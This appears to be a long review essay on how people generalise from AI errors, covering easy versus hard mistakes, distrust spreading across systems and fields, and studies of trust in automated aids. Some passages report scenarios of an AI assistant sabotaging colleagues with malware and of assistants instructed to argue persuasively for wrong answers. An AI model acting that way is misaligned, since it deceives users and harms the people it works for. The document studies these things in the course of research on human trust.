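Nobody told the participants the right answers. They noticed nearly all eight errors in the easy sentences, but they must have accepted at least four or five of the eight, on average, in the impossible ones. Some explained that they had said yes when in doubt. People who saw the easy errors agreed with 64% of all the labels and judged 66% to be correct, so they did not apply an extra penalty for elementary errors. The results therefore support the explanation that people noticed more of the easy errors over the ability model. Noticing matters less in the experiments with ChatGPT and Dewey, because participants learned which mathematics answers were wrong and other parents had rated Dewey's failures as equally useless.

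The lawyer would notice basic errors in AI's tax answers but miss equally basic ones in its medical answers. That difference alone would make her harder on AI in tax than in medicine. But the tax errors she notices could still change how she treats medical answers.

Earlier experiments with automated aids found this kind of spillover within a single task. People searched for targets with an aid that missed them either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. Those who saw the aid miss easy targets also trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where it missed none. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. A second experiment, in which some aids erred on both easy and difficult trials, had similar results whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

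This is clearer evidence of overcorrection than the mathematics experiment, because people rejected good help and did worse as a result. It also resembles the lawyer's situation, since she can catch the easy errors but needs help with the difficult cases. However, the aid and the task stayed the same throughout.

### An experiment that found little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks reduced reliance more than errors on hard tasks, though they had expected this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

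Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. A random price determined whether they could use it, so it was in their interest to bid what using it was worth to them. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

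The bids were low, given that the tool had just succeeded nine times in ten. Someone who does not mind risk would value a chance to win 50 cents at 27 cents if they thought they had a 54% chance of winning. The tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the best and worst versions, but the chance implied by the bids fell by only 12. However, participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

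The difference between easy and hard tasks was also much smaller than in the mathematics experiment. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with one fork or similar complication. Most adults could draw any of them, so errors on the hard diagrams may have looked nearly as silly as errors on the easy ones. In the mathematics experiment, about 9% of people had failed the easy problems that ChatGPT got wrong, and 77% had failed the hard ones.

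People also had more evidence in this experiment. In the mathematics experiment, they saw one result and had to guess what it meant. Here they saw ten results, arranged roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and then a summary. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones, which would leave her average bid unchanged.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*. A pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what users expected, and clear if they can tell where the tool will fail. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it does superhuman arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams were unexpected but no harder to learn than errors on complex ones. The researchers propose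 testing the idea with errors that occur at random or depend on something easy to miss, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect these to reduce reliance more than surprising errors with an obvious pattern.

The results are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. Easy errors could have lowered bids by two or three cents more than hard ones, which is about the same drop that two extra errors caused. Easy errors also lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI is slightly more than hard ones did, but the difference would not be significant in a standard two-sided test.

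People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. This difference appeared only in a subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it fits the idea that people project more when they know less about AI. Hospital directors with little other experience of AI may be especially likely to do so.

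### How far AI finds hard what people find hard

The lawyer's assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI is mistaken only to the extent that the two kinds of difficulty differ. ChatGPT's performance on school mathematics is an extreme case, because its accuracy was about the same on problems people find easy and problems they find hard. Other studies mostly find a partial overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI.

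*HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores. The correlation for GPT-5 was 0.47. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, models also tended to do better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which none of the three human judgments was correct.

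Models also fail at things people find trivial. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in word puzzles, models missed easy words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, though the words were in their vocabulary. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that tasks that were easy for people were also easier for models, but that the larger models of the time still had no range of easy tasks that they always got right.

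When marking pupils' short answers, people and AI tend to have difficulty with different things. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of AI marking and found that how much human markers agreed with each other did not predict how well AI agreed with them. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking guide is vague, whereas AI often has trouble with children's spelling.

But even if a model fails easy and hard tasks equally often, its failure on an easy task can be informative, provided that better models fail easy tasks much less often than worse ones. Dreyfuss and Raux could not show this with a single model. *The Shared Word* has results for several. On the puzzles that people found easiest, a small Mistral model failed 92% of the time and the larger Aya Expanse 32B 53%. On the hardest, they failed 96.5% and 82% of the time. If someone thought an answer was equally likely to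 have come from either model, learning that it was wrong should raise the probability that it came from the weaker one to 63% for an easy puzzle, but only to 54% for a hard one. For these two models, easy failures reveal more than hard ones, as the ability model predicts, though the difference is much smaller than in the lawyer's example.

### When an elementary error is evidence about another field

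The experiments on elementary errors each tested people within a single kind of work, such as mathematics, parenting advice or diagrams. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see abilities in distant fields as less closely linked. This would explain why Vafa and colleagues found that seeing AI answer one question usually didn't change people's beliefs about how it would answer another. An elementary error that a lawyer sees AI make in tax is evidence about AI in medicine if the same cause is present there.

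The chatbot's invention of a rule meets this test, because language models also invent references in biomedicine. The error is weaker evidence that the chatbot lacks medical knowledge, because how often a model invents things is only loosely linked to its general ability. She should therefore check that any medical study it cites exists, but she need not conclude that its explanations are worthless.

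By contrast, a chatbot that misses the word "papa" in a puzzle may have trouble only with spelling. A competent person would hardly ever miss it, but the error has little bearing on whether the chatbot can explain a prescription.

An invented tax rule is weak evidence about the triage tool unless both systems run on the same language model. Even an elementary error by the tool itself could have a narrow cause. Suppose it ranks an unconscious man as non-urgent because nobody entered his blood pressure and the software treats a blank as normal. The tool could rank most patients well but repeat this dangerous mistake whenever the blood pressure is missing. A nurse who sees the error may conclude that the tool is useless for judging urgency and waste time distrusting every ranking, but dismissing the error as a fluke would endanger the next patient with a blank field.

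The lawyer may not realise that a triage error is elementary, so she would need to ask a nurse. A chatbot would be a poor substitute. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard people would find exam questions correlated at only 0.34 with the questions' actual difficulty.

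## Experiments on carry-over to other AI systems

A lawyer may distrust a hospital's triage tool because her chatbot invented a tax rule, even if the two systems share only the label "AI". Marketing scholars and psychologists have studied this carry-over by having people read about one AI's failure and then predict how another will perform. Engineering psychologists had earlier studied people who used several automated aids at once, one of which was faulty.

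### News of one algorithm's failure

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies with 3,724 people. They preregistered every study, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first study, participants read an adapted news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, then a reassessment cut this to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

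Those who had read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32, and those who had read about the person gave 4.84. The other studies had similar results.

| Reported failure | What participants then judged | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas | Disability benefits, Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Universal Credit, United Kingdom | Social Security, Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 |
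| Unemployment fraud checks, Michigan | The same checks in their own state | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan | Unemployment benefits, Arkansas | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Consumer complaints, federal bureau | Consumer complaints, own state | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Child abuse monitoring, Allegheny County | The same work in Rhode Island | 5.42 | 4.45 |

The participants in the third row all worked or had trained in computing, engineering or high technology. Their gap of 0.52 points is almost the same as the 0.51 points in the row above, whose sample matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. In the unemployment benefits study, Longoni and colleagues also gave 502 people a 16-question test on AI and algorithms. People who knew more showed the same gap as people who knew less. However, people can know a lot about AI in general without knowing whether Michigan and Arkansas use similar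 software, which is what they would need to know.

Some of the human versions of the stories were odd. One was headlined "Poorly trained Universal Credit person forces people into hunger and debt". Readers may have found it hard to believe that one clerk could do so much damage, or that another state would also leave the work to a single clerk.

### Why people expect other algorithms to fail too

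Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with a finding from social psychology, that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Participants in the unemployment benefits study rated how similar such algorithms, or such employees, were to each other across the country. They rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 and employees 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in predictions of failure. But participants rated similarity after making their predictions, so some may have chosen ratings to fit those predictions. They may also have reasoned that copies of a program are identical and clerks are not, which has nothing to do with group membership.

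A further experiment with 403 people is better evidence, because the researchers changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read an extra note saying that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Without the note, the average rating was 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With a note about differences, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. (Longoni and colleagues write at one point that the note raised the algorithm's rating, but this must be a slip, since the averages they report fell.)

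In another study, 304 people read that an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most disability benefits wrong, and then judged a system in Ohio. They rated the chance of errors at 5.39 for another algorithm and 4.60 for another person. The rating was 4.30 when an algorithm in Ohio would make the first calculation and a person the final decision.

Longoni and colleagues conclude that people do not see an algorithm with a human overseer as part of an out-group. A simpler explanation is that people expect the overseer to catch mistakes. They may expect too much, since an overseer can accept the algorithm's errors. Directors who hear that a nurse reviews a triage tool's rankings might worry less about its errors before anyone has measured how many wrong rankings the nurse catches.

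### Whether this is overgeneralisation

*Algorithmic Transference* claims in its subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. This is true only if reading about a failure changes what people expect of other systems, and the change is too large.

None of the 13 studies had a group that read about no failure, so they don't directly show that expectations changed. People who already thought that algorithms were worse than clerks at working out benefits would rate the second algorithm as more likely to fail even if they ignored the story. In one of the studies, with 400 people, the gap in expected failure between algorithm and person was larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology, and there was no clear gap among people who felt comfortable with it. Longoni and colleagues take this to mean that uncomfortable people carry failures over more, but these people may have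 expected algorithms to fail before they read the story.

The experiment with the note partly makes up for the missing group. Someone who simply thinks algorithms are bad at this work has no reason to rate one less harshly after learning that algorithms differ from one another. Yet the note lowered the algorithm's rating by 0.64 points, which suggests that the story about Michigan had raised it by roughly that much. The story's true effect could be larger, because the note reduced perceived similarity without eliminating it, or smaller, if participants took the note as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

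It is harder to tell whether people generalized too much from the first system's failure, because in nearly every study the second system did the same job, and a failure at a job is evidence about other systems that do it. For example, disability rules may be too complicated for any current algorithm, or the records states feed into these algorithms may be poor everywhere.

The comparison with people doesn't settle the matter either, because algorithms that do the same job may really be more alike than clerks who do the same job. In the lawyer's worked example, two errors in ten answers raised the chance that her chatbot was shaky from 30% to 63%. If the link between two algorithms is 0.5, the chance that the second is shaky should rise to 47%. If the link between two clerks is 0.1, the same record from one clerk should raise the chance that the other is shaky only to 33%. It would then be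 right to generalise more from the algorithm than from the clerk.

Longoni and colleagues doubt that government algorithms have much in common, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. That is a fair point about benefit calculators, but not about products that share an underlying language model. Two tax assistants with different names may send the lawyer's question to the same model. If one invents a rule, she should be very suspicious of the other.

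Errors also overlap between models. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a comparison of more than 350 models, which gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when they erred, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones did. So if the lawyer's chatbot gets a tax rule wrong, she has some reason to suspect that a competitor's chatbot will make the same mistake. A triage tool doesn't answer tax questions, so this overlap gives her no reason to distrust its rankings.

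#### Effects on willingness to use a service

Longoni and colleagues also asked three groups whether they would apply for a public service that used another algorithm or another person. In each group, those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing than those who had read about a person's. For example, parents of children under 18 and people expecting a child rated their reluctance to apply for family assistance at 3.97 out of 7 after reading about the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after reading about the person's.

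In the three studies, predictions of further errors accounted for only about 24% to 30% of the difference in willingness. The rest must have had another source, perhaps a dislike of letting a machine decide who gets help. People could have felt that dislike before they read about any failure, so these results are weak evidence that one algorithm's mistakes make people less willing to use services that rely on another.

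How a report describes a failure also matters. Another 299 people read about miscalculated unemployment benefits that were blamed on an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the chance of the same failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The lawyer may therefore think worse of her own hospital's tool if she reads that "an AI" at another hospital sent heart attack patients to the waiting room than if she reads that a software company's product did.

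### The belief that AI cannot change

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in different contexts and attributes the result to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

Researchers had already suggested that people abandon an algorithm after it errs because they believe AI can't learn. This belief explains less well why they would turn against a second algorithm. Someone who holds it will expect a chatbot that invented rules to keep inventing them, but to expect the same of a competitor's chatbot, she must also think that chatbot has the same fault. Dai and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to need something like perceived similarity as well.

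The two explanations suggest different remedies. If carry-over comes mainly from perceived similarity between systems, telling people how the systems differ should reduce it. If it comes mainly from a belief that AI is inflexible, showing people that developers find and fix errors should help more. In the call-centre experiment, seeing software improve did preserve people's reliance on it, but that experiment involved only one program.

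### Blaming all AIs for one AI's conduct

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied moral blame instead of mistakes and included groups that read about no wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing went wrong.

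Participants rated how likely the assistant was to act well or badly in other ways, such as rescuing someone in danger or breaking the law against orders. They answered the same questions about chatbot or human assistants as a group. Those who had read about the sabotage expected worse conduct from both the assistant and the group, and thought both deserved less moral concern. The effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans, so this experiment did not show the kind of gap Longoni and colleagues found.

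In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant this time had a name, Ezal, and the questions about the group concerned AIs or humans in general. Sabotage by an AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but sabotage by a human no longer lowered their opinion of humans, even though people judged the human saboteur more harshly than the AI.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that it arises because people see AIs as more alike than humans. Differences in experience could also produce it. Most people have known far more humans than AIs, and under Bayes' rule one more bad case should change an estimate less when the estimate is based on more experience.

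It is also unclear which change between the two experiments mattered. The later experiment both named the assistant and broadened the group, and either change could have stopped people from holding one human's sabotage against others. The lawyer's chatbot invented a rule, which is very different from deliberate sabotage, so these results apply to her only if she thinks of the invented rule as a lie.

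### One faulty aid among several sound ones

Pilots and plant operators often supervise several automated aids at once. When one aid is faulty, they may judge each aid by its own record, which engineering psychologists call *component-specific trust*, or they may trust the other aids less too, which is called *system-wide trust*.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant where one of three subsystems sometimes failed. It reports that participants' trust in that subsystem could change without any change in their trust in the other two.

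Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants tracked a target in a simulated drone mission while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system. With only two aids, though, the less reliable one made up half of the automation they saw.

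Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. The first gauge's aid was right 70% of the time, and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid made people depend less on the other seven whether it raised false alarms or missed real failures, but false alarms had the larger effect. Similarly, nurses might learn to ignore a sound heart monitor if a triage tool keeps ranking healthy patients as urgent, even though the tool's missed heart attacks are more dangerous than its false alarms.

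This is clearer evidence of overcorrection than the studies of news stories, because the other aids never made a mistake and people who doubted them missed out on accurate help. Combining the aids into one estimate also hides how unreliable the faulty one is. The average reliability of the eight aids is (70% + 7 × 100%) / 8, or about 96%. Someone who applied that figure to all of them would trust the seven good aids about 4 points too little and the faulty one about 26 points too much. Similarly, a hospital that has a single opinion of "our AI" may check its good tools slightly too much and its worst tool far too little.

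#### Making the aids seem separate

Simple attempts to help people tell the aids apart have had limited success. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received feedback on how each component was performing. People no longer trusted all the components equally, but the faulty one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. In another experiment, four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust still spread between them.

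Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to adjust the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through voice assistants. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, while others had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation always worked at first, then began to fail 40% of the time in one room.

When a single assistant ran all four rooms, a fault in one room changed the students' reported trust for every room. When each room had its own assistant, reported trust fell only for the faulty room. In both groups, students used the automation less only in the faulty room, so the number of assistants affected their reported trust but not their use of the automation.

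Separate voices could also mislead people. If the same language model answers for all four assistants, a fault in one may well be present in the others, and users who think of them as four individuals will carry over too little of what they learn from one assistant's mistakes. Makers choose names and voices to present their products a certain way, so users sometimes can learn very little from them about what the products share.

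#### Fighter pilots

Experienced operators may not need such help. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator supervised four drones at a time, watching for errors and choosing one for a strike. In four of the six missions, one drone was unreliable.

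The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities made no clear difference, perhaps because the pilots were already judging each one separately. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study. The pilots also knew the work well enough to recognise a drone's errors for themselves, which the lawyer will not be able to do with the triage tool.

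### Changing the field as well as the system

Most of these experiments change the AI system but keep the task the same. The largest change in the studies by Longoni and colleagues is from British welfare payments to American Social Security, and the aids in the gauge experiments all did the same job. Manoli and colleagues asked about very different kinds of behaviour, but they measured people's opinions of AI's morals, not its competence.

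Only three experiments with results clearly change both the system and the task, and they involve vehicles rather than modern AI. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and asked a control group to imagine the same flight without the fault. Participants rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. People who had imagined the fault trusted all the devices less than the control group did, even though most had nothing to do with oxygen masks.

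Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, repeated this with 94 Americans. In a second experiment, they asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full, and to rate the light, the cruise control, the reversing camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. Rice and colleagues report that distrust spread to the other devices in both experiments. Trust fell much more for some devices than for others, so people did not simply treat the vehicle as a single unit. The main statistical test averages over all five devices, including the one that failed, which makes the spread to the other four hard to measure.

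The researchers tested whether personal characteristics predicted who would lose trust in the unrelated devices. Age, education and knowledge of automation did not. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. This explains little, because asking people how they feel about such failures is close to asking whether failures lower their trust.

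Participants in these experiments didn't have to act on their distrust, and some of it was reasonable. The same airline maintains the oxygen masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one could mean that its mechanics are careless with the other. A rental company that ignores a broken fuel light may also neglect the brakes. But the lawyer's chatbot and the hospital's triage tool are not maintained by the same people. If people carry distrust over to the same extent between unconnected AI products, it will be less justified.

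*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) sets out to study a question closer to the lawyer's case: whether watching one algorithm do badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. It suggests that this may happen because people lose confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, and that the effect may depend on *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The abstract presents these as hypotheses and gives no results, so it does not yet help to predict how she will vote.

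## Studies of experts inside and outside their own field

The lawyer is an expert in tax but a novice in triage, whereas most people in the carry-over experiments were novices at everything they judged. If she ignores the chatbot's invented rule when the hospital board votes, she may be showing Gell-Mann amnesia. Crichton described this in newspaper readers, and bloggers such as Nielsen now describe it in chatbot users. Testing whether people do this with AI would require asking the same people to judge AI both inside and outside their own field. A short search found no study that did so, though a longer search might find one. The nearest evidence comes from experts who judged AI in their own field, and from ordinary people who moved from questions they felt sure about to questions they did not.

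### What a direct test would need

Suppose researchers ask lawyers how often a chatbot is right about law and about medicine, but first have half of them read some of its legal answers, several of them plainly wrong. The lawyers who didn't read the answers estimate 85% for both fields, while those who did estimate 70% for law. The second group's estimate for medicine then shows how much of their distrust carried over, from none if it is still 85%, as Gell-Mann amnesia predicts, to all of it if it is 70%.

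Without the first group, the result would be hard to interpret. Breunig's acquaintances say that chatbots handle nearly everything except the speaker's own line of work, and a survey might well find the same. But a lawyer who knows how intricate tax law is may doubt, before ever using a chatbot, that one could master it. Her low opinion of its legal work would then not come from errors she had seen. The researchers would also need a group of doctors, because the chatbot may really be better at medicine than at law. If each group trusted it more in the other's field, at least one group would be wrong about where it performs better.

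Even leaving the estimate for medicine unchanged might not be a mistake. Whether it is depends on how closely the chatbot's performance in the two fields is linked, and on whether the lawyers had good reason to expect 85% initially.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to a human expert's error in two fields. In one, 166 people imagined being patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan. In the other, 157 people dealt with an academic adviser. In both fields, people thought less of the expert after the mistake, while their trust in an AI that corrected it changed little. The study doesn't test whether seeing AI fail in one's own field affects trust in AI elsewhere, because the errors were human, the judges were laypeople, and different people judged each field. Similar reactions in two fields also don't show that a reaction in one affects judgments in the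 other. A lawyer and a doctor might each lose 15 points of trust in AI after it makes an error in their own work, without changing their opinion of how it does in the other's.

### Experts judging AI in their own field

Studies usually examine experts only within their own field. *LLM or Human?* (2026), for example, had machine-learning researchers judge summaries of machine-learning papers, and did not track how their trust changed with experience.

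For *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts in subjects from toxicology to ballroom dance to write ten questions each and grade the answers of two early chatbots, ChatGPT and YouChat. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two of five grades for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two. Seven experts gave at least one answer the lowest grade. Three of the ten would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, and seven would recommend it for general questions about their field.

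At least four of the ten must therefore have given an answer the lowest grade and still recommended ChatGPT to the public. They had just graded the answers, so they probably remembered the errors. They may have thought that a mistake matters less to a curious amateur than to a professional, but an amateur is also less likely to notice it. If a doctor on the hospital board tells the lawyer that a chatbot is fine for general medical questions, the lawyer will use it without being able to spot its mistakes as well as the doctor can.

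Experts miss errors too. The neuroscientist in the group gave full marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article neither she nor the researchers could find. The percentages are only rough because there were just ten experts, whom Peskoff and Stewart recruited through people they knew. Both chatbots are also far behind today's.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They started with expectations formed on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, then adjusted them during the session as they learned what the new system could and could not do. Their own knowledge let them correct these expectations. The lawyer could do the same with a second tax chatbot, but she could watch the triage tool for a week and still have no basis for revising her first impression.

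### Expertise as private feedback

A lawyer trained in tax can tell whether a chatbot has answered a tax question correctly, but she can't judge its answer to a medical question in the same way. A set of experiments published in November 2026 shows how much difference being able to check the answers makes.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants answered every question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, they could change their answer.

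The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record on questions about which the participant had felt very sure. For some participants the assistant argued for the right answer every time, for some it did so half the time, and for others it argued for the wrong answer every time. In only some of the experiments did people learn the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer, to test how far the participant now trusted it.

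| Fifth question | Told the right answers | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they felt unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they felt unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The right answer they felt surest of (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The right answer they felt surest of (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

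People relied much more on the assistant with the better record when they received feedback, but its record made no clear difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance.

The 67% does not show good judgement, because the assistant in the third experiment argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation regardless of its record. These people gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Feedback protected people whose assistant had always been wrong, but it left people with a good assistant more vulnerable when that assistant finally misled them. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's tax answers for a year and finds them all correct may be similarly vulnerable when she asks it about her mother's prescription.

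#### Why the group without feedback looks like amnesia

Outside her field, the lawyer is like the participants without feedback. She hears a fluent case for an answer, decides whether to accept it, and never finds out whether she was right. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) altered chatbots to favour fringe physics papers on gravitational waves and on a constant that governs the strength of electromagnetism. Non-experts found the misleading answers hard to detect.

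The second experiment by Jones and colleagues found something like the Gell-Mann amnesia that Crichton described. On the first four questions, where participants felt sure, the always-wrong assistant changed their minds 53% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 83% for the always-right one. In a survey afterwards, participants with the always-wrong assistant also said that it had been wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But when they reached a question they felt unsure about, they followed it just as readily as other participants followed the always-right assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

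This can be explained without forgetting. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant on two questions. Even someone who remembered every conversation and fully trusted her own answers would have scored both assistants at two out of four, and could have told them apart only by the quality of their arguments. A tax lawyer who feels sure about tax is right far more than half the time, so she can learn much more from the errors she catches than these participants could.

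#### What happened after people learned of the errors

The first experiment matches the lawyer's whole story better, because its participants learned about the assistant's errors on questions where they felt sure, and then judged its answer to a question where they felt unsure. The always-wrong assistant changed 56% of participants' minds in the first conversation in which it disagreed with them, but only 35% by the fourth. On the fifth question, the figure rose to 61%.

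People had not forgotten the errors, despite that rise. The assistant that made them still persuaded people less often than the one with a perfect record, which persuaded them 95% of the time. Without feedback, the two assistants were equally persuasive. People probably followed the bad one more on the fifth question because they had so little confidence in their own answer (21% on average, against 91% for the first four). So the errors still reduced its influence on an unfamiliar topic, but people's lack of an alternative partly offset this. The lawyer may remember the invented tax rule and still accept a chatbot's account of a prescription because she has no answer of her own.

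They also relied on the bad assistant too much. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were, and the observed 61% was significantly higher. When a source has answered all four of its two-option questions wrongly, it makes sense to lean towards the answer it argues against. Participants rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

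They learned from feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves as well as the assistant. This may also have contributed to their reaction, but it does not apply to the lawyer. She was right when she caught the chatbot's mistake, and will probably trust her own judgement more afterwards.

#### Where the comparison with an overseer fails

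The same assistant handled all five questions, and the unsure question was of the same general kind as the others, so the experiments did not directly test a different product in a different field. The errors were also unnatural, because the researchers had ordered the assistant to defend them. Participants could not tell this from honest error. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations. This difference matters for carry-over because an assistant's ignorance may be limited to tax law, while an assistant built to mislead its users could do so on any subject.

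The triage tool also gives no arguments for its rankings. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message with the assistant's answer instead of a conversation. These messages changed participants' minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. A nurse may therefore find a bare ranking easier to resist than a chatbot that gives arguments for its answer. But when participants got no feedback, the source's record again made no clear difference (19% followed the good source and 16% the bad one), so the nurse would not necessarily be better at telling a good tool from a bad one.

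Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students in their early twenties, and nobody paid them for correct answers. They might have argued harder if they had been paid, though perhaps not much harder. Judging by its title, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized* (2026) reports an effect of AI advice that persists when people are paid for accuracy.

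Participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly were more often right on their own, but the assistant persuaded them as often as it persuaded the others. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is little evidence about people with twenty years in a profession. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were modestly better at resisting persuasion.

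The fourth experiment compared AI assistants with human ones, using adults recruited online who all received feedback. An AI that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people on the last question, and one that had been right only twice persuaded 55%. For human assistants the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem readier to assume that an AI's past performance will continue than that a person's will, which fits the finding by Longoni and colleagues that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure. However, the human assistants were other participants who often explained even correct answers badly, which may have limited how much a good record could help them.

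### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without feedback on an AI's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident in their own judgment.

In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each couple, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The first 20 couples were ones that people tend to feel confident about, according to a pilot study, and the last ten were ones that people tend to feel unsure about. Participants never learned any of the outcomes, but they could earn a one-dollar bonus for being right about one randomly chosen couple.

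Each participant worked with one of three models. All three were right about 14 of the first 20 couples, but one matched the usual human answer on 8 of those couples, another on 14 and the third on all 20. The three models made identical predictions for the last ten couples, but people whose model had always matched the usual answer switched to its prediction more often than people whose model had mostly differed from the usual answer, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand. They followed it more whether or not its prediction was correct.

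They were rewarding the wrong quality. Most people confidently misjudged six of the first 20 couples. The model that agreed with them least was right about all six and could have corrected them, while the model that always agreed repeated all six mistakes.

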